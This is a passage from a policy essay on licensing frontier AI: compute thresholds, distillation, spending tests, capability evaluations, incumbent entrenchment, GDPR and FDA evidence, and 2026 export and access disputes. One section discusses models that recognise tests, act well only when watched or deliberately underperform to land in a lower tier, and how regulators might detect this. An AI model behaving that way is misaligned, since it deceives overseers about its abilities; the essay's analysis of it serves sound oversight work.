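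The table may exaggerate the danger from small sites. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from a few changes that help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues at larger scales, someone with 100 chips would gain less from new methods than a leading laboratory does. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so extending the results to frontier models is quite speculative. Ho also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, and data can help a small developer too.

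A regulator that wants to watch only the leading models would instead have to raise its threshold over time, because the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years to keep its place relative to the frontier. That is 2,500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP to which it would have to fall to keep covering the same abilities if *k* is 10.

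France and Germany, like Erben and colleagues, want to concentrate on fewer models, while *The Closing Window* argues for continuing to cover the same dangerous abilities. Tiers can partly reconcile these aims. The top tier's threshold could rise with the frontier, where nobody knows what the next model will do, while the threshold for basic duties falls as dangerous abilities take less compute to reach. But those basic duties would have to be very light, because they would apply to many models. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, and only about half were notable enough for its main database.

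Erben and colleagues suggest a formula that would move a threshold automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest run, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Officials wouldn't have to argue about each change, but one company's very large run could immediately release its smaller competitors from their duties. A formula based on the general trend would be steadier.

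### Computing at use time and learning from other models

Compute thresholds are based on the idea that training largely determines what a model can do. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have also improved answers by letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it. This extra compute does not count towards a training threshold, although it can make the same model much more capable.

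OpenAI's o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and a few months later o3-mini matched o1 on both. Epoch AI thinks the mini models were probably below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the European presumption would not have covered them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether hundreds of mini models working together are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

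A tier system based on training compute could have put GPT-5 in a lower tier than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced. GPT-5 used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Larger training runs have not always been the best use of a company's chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies choose between spending computing power on initial training, later training and use, and reports that a shortage had recently made larger initial runs less attractive.

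Distillation causes a different problem, because a model that learns from a parent model's answers needs far less computing of its own. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent's measured ability for about 3% of the compute. Applied to a parent that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same saving would give a student that needed

0.03 × 3 × 10²⁶ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is below both the Californian and European thresholds. BERT was a small model by current standards, and a copy of a frontier model might lose more ability, so this is only an illustration.

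Counting the parent's compute, as Aguirre would, puts the student in its parent's tier. But it is hard to decide how far this rule should extend. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a large model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a small model. If the small model inherits the large one's compute, perhaps every later model with that design should inherit it too. If a person contributed half of the idea for the design, it is unclear how much of the large model's compute to count.

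Training compute thresholds also raise simpler questions, such as whether to count a run that fails and restarts. If a model keeps learning after release, its training total could grow every day, and it might move into a higher licensing tier while customers are using it. A licence could address this by limiting how much further training the model may have before the regulator reviews it again.

### Regulating large developers instead of models

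Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply to large AI developers, regardless of which models they are training. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay that let Silicon Valley Bank grow through a tier before that tier's duties applied. The dollar figure is an example, and legislators could instead count only spending on computing or combine several tests.

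Some dangers have little to do with any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also connect a model that can act independently but knows little biology to a weaker one with dangerous biological knowledge, and cause harm that neither would cause alone. Rules for the whole company can cover its security, staff and internal use of AI, just as banking rules cover far more than individual loans.

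A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups and keep the regulator's attention on a few companies, five to ten in the United States by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. They expect it to need changing less often than a FLOP threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. Spending is also easier for legislators to understand than FLOP.

That expectation may be too optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so a company that spends $300 million one year could spend more than $1 billion the next without gaining on its competitors. A fixed spending threshold would cover more companies each year, much as a fixed compute threshold covers more models.

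The stronger objection is that companies below the threshold might still build dangerous models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated models by their compute and training cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A test of total spending is even less sensitive to such a model than a test of training cost.

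The price of catching up shows how serious this could become. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, and each dollar buys 49% more computing a year, as it has since 2023, the cost falls by a factor of about 15. A training run that costs $1 billion today could be repeated two years later for

$1 billion ÷ 14.9² ≈ $4.5 million.

Research, salaries and failed attempts would add a lot to this, but a company could still match a formerly dangerous model for far less than $1 billion. An international scheme would also depend on the accounts of companies that some governments own or protect. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they may struggle to establish a state-backed laboratory's true budget, which may be spread across several ministries.

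Defenders of compute thresholds add that these thresholds already direct regulation mainly at rich companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a large training run costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without anyone having to check their finances. Erben and colleagues also regard compute as the best measure available before release, despite its faults.

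Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a combination in which one large model brings the developer under rules that cover everything it does. California's law partly works this way. For a licensing scheme, the combination seems better than either test alone. The company's licence would cover its security and management, but each large training run would need its own tier, because a careful company can plan a dangerous run. A small company that planned such a run would also need a licence, regardless of its past spending.

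### Capability tests as a second stage

Compute is a poor guide to particular abilities. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The article therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter. A model that crossed it would be examined more closely, and any further steps would depend on the results.

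Under the three-level scheme in the first section, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would apply for a level 2 licence, which would require tests at several points during training. If the half-trained model was unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks, the developer would have to stop and apply for a level 3 licence, which requires a safety case and resident inspectors. If the finished model was weak in every dangerous field, the regulator could relax the rules on its release.

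Doing the stages in this order also reduces a bad incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. A compute threshold removes much of that reason, because every developer above it must run the tests. It does not help with models below the threshold, so the regulator would also need a power like the Commission's to designate such a model after a warning.

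A good score shows that a model has an ability, but a bad score is harder to interpret. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, given the model too little time or left out a tool it needed. The model may also have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

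A model that recognises a test could behave well only because it thinks someone is checking, which would make it look safer than it is. It could also deliberately do badly on a capability test and end up in too low a tier. Recognising a test does not prove that a model will do either, but a developer might even train it to underperform. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

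Regulators can make it harder to understate a model's abilities by keeping some tests secret and building them from real work. They can also give the model a little extra training on a task. If its score suddenly jumps, that would suggest that it had been holding back or that the first test was poor. After release, they can compare the results with what customers get the model to do. None of these checks is conclusive. A sensible rule would let one convincing test move a model up a tier, but require several kinds of evidence to move it down. The Basel Committee's rule for home supervisors who override a bank's score is lopsided in the same way.

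### Two American proposals from 2024

In its *Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI* (2024), Gladstone AI, a small company that the US State Department had hired to study the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a new federal agency set two thresholds. Developers would need permission to train and release models above the lower threshold, and training above the higher one would be illegal. As an example, the plan put the higher threshold just above the compute used to train the leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

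Epoch AI estimates those models at 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ceiling would have been around or below 10²⁶. Less than a year later, Grok-3 used several times as much. The agency could raise the ceiling to allow the next generation of models once developers had shown that the existing ones were safe, or lower it if testers found dangerous abilities in them. Plan A later used much the same idea for its rising ceiling, but two governments would make the decision.

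The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a draft law in April 2024 called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It sorted AI systems into four levels of concern:

| Level of concern | What the level means | Starting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely to have abilities that pose major security risks | Under 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Medium | A small chance of such abilities | At least 10²⁴ FLOP |
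| High | A significant chance of such abilities | At least 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Extremely high | Already has at least one such ability | Results of capability tests |

Developers would have needed permits for high-concern systems. The draft used compute to assign the levels based on possible danger and tests to assign the level based on danger already found, which makes it an early version of two-stage assignment. The regulator could have changed the initial FLOP figures, and would have had to do so quickly. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 would both have been of medium concern, although DeepSeek-V3 used less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute and was the better model. At Ho's best guess for *k*, abilities that took 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2024 would have needed only 10²⁴ by April 2026, which is the bottom of the medium level.

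## Whether licensing would entrench the leading companies

A licensing threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover many companies that a threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt, and the smaller ones would find licences hardest to afford. Critics therefore fear that licensing would entrench the firms already at the frontier when the rules begin. Some supporters share this worry. Smith favours licences but concedes that sprawling, complex rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies.

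### How a licence could protect incumbents

Much of the cost of a licence is fixed. A developer needs a security team, outside testers and lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large company can spread the cost over more customers. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) draws a comparison with medicines, citing a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new one to the American market. That figure covers all research and development, so approval alone must cost much less.

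Delay also hurts newcomers more than incumbents. An incumbent can keep selling its last model while a regulator reviews the next one, but a newcomer has to pay its staff with nothing to sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for a standard application in 2018. Epoch AI reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and at that rate it would almost quadruple during a ten-month review.

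Incumbents may also shape the standard. Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, and AI companies know far more than most officials about testing models. If the incumbents' methods become the official tests, a rival with an unusual design may struggle to pass. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, gives the extreme example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly each route and approved no new major airline in 40 years.

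A licence can also work as a mark of trust. A hospital might buy only from developers with the highest licence, even for work that a smaller model could do. The lower tier would mean only that the model took less compute to train, but customers could easily take it as a sign of poor quality.

The effect of a ceiling depends on what happens to existing models. If the ceiling stops the leaders from advancing, others can catch up, as Plan A expects. But if models already above it stay on sale, no newcomer can lawfully match them. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would have given xAI this advantage, since Grok-3 was already over the treaty's limit.

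### The case against licensing

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that concentration would itself be dangerous. If thousands of products use the same model, one security flaw affects them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it misjudges may be rejected everywhere. A few developers would also gain great influence over what people may say to chatbots and what they come to believe. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits build and test advanced models.

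They also consider licensing unenforceable, because training is getting cheaper and malicious developers can ignore the law. An unenforceable rule is unlikely to be a serious barrier to competition, though it could be one if honest start-ups obeyed it and others did not. They cite Falcon as a cheap model, trained on 384 chips in 60 days at an estimated cost of under $1 million. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This is roughly a fortieth of ControlAI's threshold, so Falcon's developer would not have needed a training licence.

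Guha and colleagues think licensing would do more harm to competition than disclosure or registration would. Overly burdensome requirements could amount to a partial ban, and fewer outsiders would be able to examine advanced models and expose their faults. Some of the studies they cite on occupational licensing find that licences raise prices or keep people out without much improvement in quality, but others find that the quality of health care improved when states began licensing it.

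Licensing could keep developers of open-weight models out of the upper tiers, however well funded they are. A licence might require a developer to check its customers' identities, watch for misuse or switch a model off. A company can do all of this for a model it keeps on its own servers, but nobody can do it for copies that other people have downloaded. Excluding open-weight developers may be justified on safety grounds, since users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. But companies that sell access would then face less competition from models that are free to download, and outside researchers would lose models they could inspect freely.

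### Are the companies above the threshold all rich?

Supporters of licensing usually reply that only a few very rich firms train models large enough to need a licence. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles instead of detailed rules, partly on the related assumption that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty.

A rough calculation shows when the reply works. Suppose that a licence costs $20 million a year in security, testing and legal work, whatever the developer's size, and that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent. Both figures are assumptions. At half its peak speed, the chip performs 1.78 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs

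10²⁶ ÷ (1.78 × 10¹⁸) × $2 ≈ $112 million.

| Developer | One large run a year | Cost of the run | Licence cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.12 billion | 1.8% |
| Challenger | 10²⁶ FLOP | $112 million | 18% |
| Small developer | 10²⁵ FLOP | $11.2 million | 178% |

Salaries and failed experiments would make the real budgets larger. If these costs tripled the totals, the shares would fall to 0.6%, 6% and 59%, but the challenger's share would still be ten times the frontier company's.

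The frontier company would hardly notice the expense. The challenger might well survive it, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) questions the common belief that compliance costs are fatal to start-ups. A delay could hurt the challenger more. If it spent $8 million a month on staff and reserved chips, a three-month wait for approval would cost $24 million, more than the licence. The small developer, which only just reaches the threshold that ControlAI proposes, would pay more for the licence than for the training run.

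So the reply is fairly strong for a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP and weak for one of 10²⁵. It also gets weaker if regulators lower the threshold as training methods improve, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $1.1 million at the same chip price.

### European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers some evidence of how compliance affects a market. Since May 2018 it has required companies to limit the personal data they handle, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

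Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for jobs such as showing advertisements and counting visitors. They visited each site repeatedly during 2018, using software that made them appear to be in France. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers. The sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

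Overall, both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, but in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. The reason the rest recovered is unclear, because websites' use of suppliers had been growing for years and there was no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. A strictly enforced licence could have a more lasting effect.

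GDPR seems to have hurt apps more. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Many of the missing apps might have found few users anyway, but NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%.

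The GDPR covered one-person app makers as well as Google, so these studies are of little use for predicting the effects of a licence that applies to ten companies, and more useful for a scheme with a low threshold. The finding about trust may apply more widely. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large suppliers partly because these seemed more likely to comply with the law. A business choosing an AI supplier is in much the same position as a website choosing an advertising firm, and if it feared legal trouble it might also prefer a large supplier, even if the smaller developer needed no licence.

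Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because the fines depended on worldwide revenue, so a website risked a large fine for a few visitors. AI developers might similarly withdraw from small countries if each country could fine them based on worldwide revenue.

### American medical devices

The FDA puts medical devices in three classes. Makers of the riskiest, in Class III, usually need approval based on clinical evidence. Makers of most Class II devices need only show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most Class I devices need no review. The agency sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, so researchers can compare that type with others whose rules stayed the same.

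In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) made this comparison using patents, insurance claims and the agency's records. After devices moved to a lower class, more companies entered the market and inventions increased in number and quality, especially among small firms with little experience. Medical procedures that used the devices became cheaper. Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase, and they fell for mature technologies and where makers faced greater liability.

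The effects were large, though many of the new devices came from established companies. According to figures in Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, a move from Class III to Class II added 2.3 new devices a year to a base of 0.5. New entrants accounted for about 30% of these, or roughly 0.7 devices a year. The review had apparently held back established companies as well as new entrants. Fiedler also describes the earlier version's safety results as mixed and somewhat noisy.

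This is better evidence about entry than the GDPR studies, because the rules required approval before sale and changed for some products but not others. It is much weaker evidence that AI developers could safely skip approval. The FDA presumably chose devices it had reason to think were safe enough for lighter rules. A faulty device also tends to injure patients one at a time, and its maker can recall it and compensate them. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would do far more harm before anyone could respond. Carpenter and Ezell likewise warn in *An FDA for AI?* that simply copying drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly.

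### What the companies asked for

Within five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation. Axios observed that none of them wanted a broad crackdown and that all three would regulate only a small class of frontier models. It also pointed out that their companies already had the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

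A company's request for regulation is weak evidence of its motives, because an executive who feared the technology and one who wanted to burden competitors might both ask for licences. The details of the request are better evidence. A company trying to keep out rivals would want rules that apply to small developers, and Amodei's plan exempts them. But an incumbent can also use its influence to keep the rules weak, and Anthropic's critics accused it of doing this in October.

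On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay the outside evaluators who tested their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

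Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model, and the judge would weigh the harm a ban might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth group that had backed licensing, complained that the judge would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also override some state laws without letting the department set its own safety standards. But Hashim preferred its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

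Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published framework might look like as a bill. He said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that it took its damage thresholds from California law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but also to prevent abuse of a substantial power. It promised to revise the section on state laws.

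On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also described years of lobbying for regulation, including work in several states on laws stronger than California's, as 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026) reported. Some readers were angry that a company's chief executive had drafted legislation at all, and accused him of trying to suppress open models that threatened Anthropic's business.

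The draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted protection from the government than that it wanted protection from rivals. Letting evaluators certify themselves and making the government meet a demanding test in court would make the rules less burdensome for every developer they covered. Anthropic also had a recent reason to want judges involved, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June without publishing any criteria. Mowshowitz takes that concern seriously but would let the government block a model first and have the company challenge the order quickly in court. Either way, the episode suggests that leading companies could shape the standards, because officials who lack their own experts will probably start from a text that one of those companies has supplied.

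### Possible remedies

Exemptions are the most familiar remedy, and both California's AI law and American banking law exempt smaller firms from their heaviest duties. But a company's size can be a poor guide to what it will build. Guha and colleagues criticise a Senate bill that would have required licences only from companies with many users, noting that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. It would be safer to exempt training runs below a set size and increase the duties gradually above it. If the small developer in the example paid $1 million for a basic licence instead of $20 million, the licence would cost 9% as much as its training run, down from 178%.

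Regulators could also give newcomers a restricted licence, as Britain does for banks. Guha and colleagues suggest a related arrangement called a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries a new product under a regulator's supervision. Financial regulators' sandbox pilots improved communication with companies and encouraged new products. A sandbox trial would let officials find out which licensing requirements were useful before every developer had to meet them. For frontier models, the sandbox would need limits on training and strong protection against theft, or it would be a way around the licence.

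An expiry date would stop a licence from becoming a permanent privilege. American certificates for holding dangerous pathogens already expire. Renewals would create work for regulators, though, and the fixed cost would again burden small developers most. In the United States, withdrawing or refusing to renew a licence could also lead to a constitutional dispute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, note the need to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Stating a fixed term from the start would make it harder for a developer to argue that it had expected to keep the licence.

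The requirements could also expire. A class of models might drop to a lower tier after three years unless the regulator published reasons for keeping it where it was. The nearest precedent is the FDA's reclassification of medical devices, although the agency does this one device type at a time and without a deadline.

Publicly funded testing would reduce the fixed cost directly. If the government did $10 million of the work in the example, the challenger's share would fall from 18% to 9%, while the frontier company's would fall by less than one percentage point. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), subsidies lower the cost of investing in safety, whereas overly strict rules can drive a provider out of the market. American and British government institutes already test frontier models, but mostly for the largest developers. A public tester would also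 not depend on developers for income. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that auditors can be captured too, which makes oversight worse.

A competition authority could review each proposed standard to check whether a cheaper one would be equally safe. Britain took a milder step in digital markets in 2021, when its competition and privacy regulators formally acknowledged that their aims could conflict and promised to cooperate more closely. AI companies might welcome some review, because *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) finds that fear of competition law may deter them from working together on safety. The authority could tell them in advance what they may share, and object if a joint safety standard mainly served to exclude other companies.

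A licence could oblige a leading developer to sell access to its models on fair terms, including to companies that compete with its own products. Telecoms regulators have long made dominant phone companies open their networks to rivals in this way. With AI, however, a competitor could use that access for distillation, training its own model on the outputs of the licensed one, and end up with a capable model that needed no licence. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting the developer check customers' identities and limit bulk use, while requiring it to give reasons whenever it turned a customer away.

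## What licensing would mean for states without a frontier developer

A start-up in Poland or Kenya may need the American government's permission to buy advanced chips or use its rivals' models, while one in California can do both even if it finds a licence to develop frontier AI too expensive. In January 2025 the United States adopted a rule that sorted countries into three groups and set different limits for each. The rule lasted four months, and no other AI rule in force has put countries in tiers.

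### The AI Diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, a week before President Biden left office. The rule covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the parameters (or weights) of the most advanced closed models.

| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of closed models trained with over 10²⁶ operations |
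|---|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands | No limit on numbers | No licence needed, on security conditions |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Kenya, Poland and Singapore | About 50,000 per country for 2025–2027 | Licence usually needed and usually refused |
| Third | About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Licence needed and usually refused | Licence needed and usually refused |

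A country in the middle group could double its allowance by signing an agreement with the US government, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* explains. Small orders, up to about 1,700 chips per company each year, did not count towards the allowance.

Companies could also apply for their own authorisations. A company based in a middle-group country could get permission for up to about 320,000 chips over two years if it met American security standards. A company based in the first group could get a single authorisation for data centres in many countries, but could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25% outside the first group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million chips could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more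 than Poland's ordinary allowance.

Fifty thousand H100 chips could have trained a leading model of early 2025 in about two months. But the allowance was fixed while the compute used to train leading models kept growing. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach about 1.15 × 10²⁸ FLOP by early 2027, and the same chips would need almost 15 years to match it.

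The rule did not restrict open-weight models or stop foreigners from using closed models over the internet. It did warn cloud companies to watch for foreign customers training advanced models on rented chips, which Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework Limiting the Diffusion* (2025) describes as a new compliance "red flag".

Under the rule, a country's group depended mainly on its relations with the United States. Poland could not have moved up by passing a better AI law, whereas a country that failed an international certifier's audit could improve and try again. The rule also split the European Union, putting 10 members in the first group and 17 in the middle one, although all 27 apply the same AI Act.

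Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the US AI diffusion rule. Two or three days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. Officials said it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The Bureau of Industry and Security told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

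Older chip controls stayed in force, and the administration bargained with buyers one at a time. In November 2025 it approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, allowing each company up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both countries had been in the middle group. Bargaining suits a rich country with something to offer, but it gives a poorer one even less certainty than a quota did.

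### The cut-off of June 2026, seen from The Hague

The Netherlands had been in the first group, but it still lost access when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Four days later, two Dutch members of parliament, Klos and Dassen, proposed a motion stating that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions (*Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen*, 2026). The European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call — this is the reckoning* (2026) demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty.

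The Dutch government was calmer. State Secretary Aerdts's answers to parliament of 31 August, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (2026), confirm that Washington gave the government no warning, that European users had no say and no right of appeal, and that no European model was as good as the two that were switched off. But the government judged that losing one model did little direct harm to Dutch competitiveness, because customers could switch to other good ones. It also noted that open-weight models were getting close to the frontier, and that much of a system's ability comes from the software built around the model.

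This is reasonable for an 18-day ban on one company. An order covering every American developer would have left Dutch companies with far fewer alternatives, and Aerdts accepts that similar decisions could do more damage in future. The government expected that companies without frontier models might eventually become worse at finding and fixing flaws in their own software, but it still advised caution about relying on a non-European model for that work.

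The government's answers were less definite about what to do. A cybersecurity law that took effect on 15 August requires operators of vital services to plan for losing a supplier, but the government would not write the plans for them. It would discuss its own preparations only in confidence. In March it had said that its budget had no room for a bid to host one of the EU's planned "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. When members of parliament asked whether the cut-off had changed its mind, it replied that the market should pay for them.

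### What other governments asked for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September, signed by leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Eleven of the first 20 countries, including Singapore, Kenya and Estonia, had been in the middle group of the AI Diffusion rule.

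The leaders wanted companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has the expertise to evaluate models. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold. In the statement, they did not mention licences or ask for a right to use frontier models or buy chips, although they did say that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

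Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the statement. Without the first two, it covered hardly any frontier developers. Britain, France and Japan did sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on 9 November. Six other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, also signed. The signatories promise to follow rigorous safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, and to build a public store of testing methods and results. The store would help a small regulator assess a foreign model, but it could not force a foreign developer to sell access to one.

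China had been gathering a different group of countries. In July, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and 10 African states, signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). A country that disliked the terms of an American-led licensing scheme could therefore join China's group instead.

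A state without a frontier developer might not escape export controls by turning to China for AI. On 16 October China proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

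The Chinese draft and the American order of June restrict nearly opposite things. The American order cut off foreigners who were using a model on Anthropic's own servers. The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using hosted models, but a government would need Chinese approval to run a restricted model in its own data centre, where Beijing could not switch it off. The draft also makes the Dutch government's hopes for open-weight models a little less secure, because many of the best ones come from China. Existing copies would stay available, but Beijing could restrict the release of later models.

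### Use, development and a vote

Late-entrant states, those with no frontier developer when the rules begin, can separately ask to use frontier models, to develop their own, or to vote on the rules. A country might care about only one of these. Kenya may mainly want reliable access for its hospitals and companies, while France, home of the developer Mistral, also wants to build its own models.

| Blueprint | Use | Development | Vote |
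|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | The joint laboratory shares tested results, some perhaps only with governments | National licence up to 10²⁷ FLOP; beyond that, only the joint laboratory | Members join the commission; the 2025 American version has them accept American standards |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No guarantee, though each country can refuse a powerful model | National licence below the caps | Members help to set the caps |
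| Trager and colleagues' certifier | Certified countries can trade in AI, but no developer has to serve them | National licence from a certified regulator | Members agree on the standard |
| *Plan A* | Observers receive access, data centres and a share of the wealth | Only in a licensed data centre and below the shared ceiling | Little or none |

Of the four plans, Plan A offers the most access but the fewest voting rights, so its observers could lose their access as Dutch users did. The other three let any member's companies apply for a licence, but a licence is of little use without chips. Members with chip factories or a leading company would have most of the influence under any voting rules.

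The three claims also differ in how they affect safety. Letting Kenyan hospitals use a model that its developer already serves elsewhere creates no new developer to supervise. Giving a second country a vote could make the rules looser or stricter. Of the three, only granting the claim to develop adds to the number of places where a dangerous model could be built or stolen.

### The case for fewer developers

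Suppose that each frontier developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

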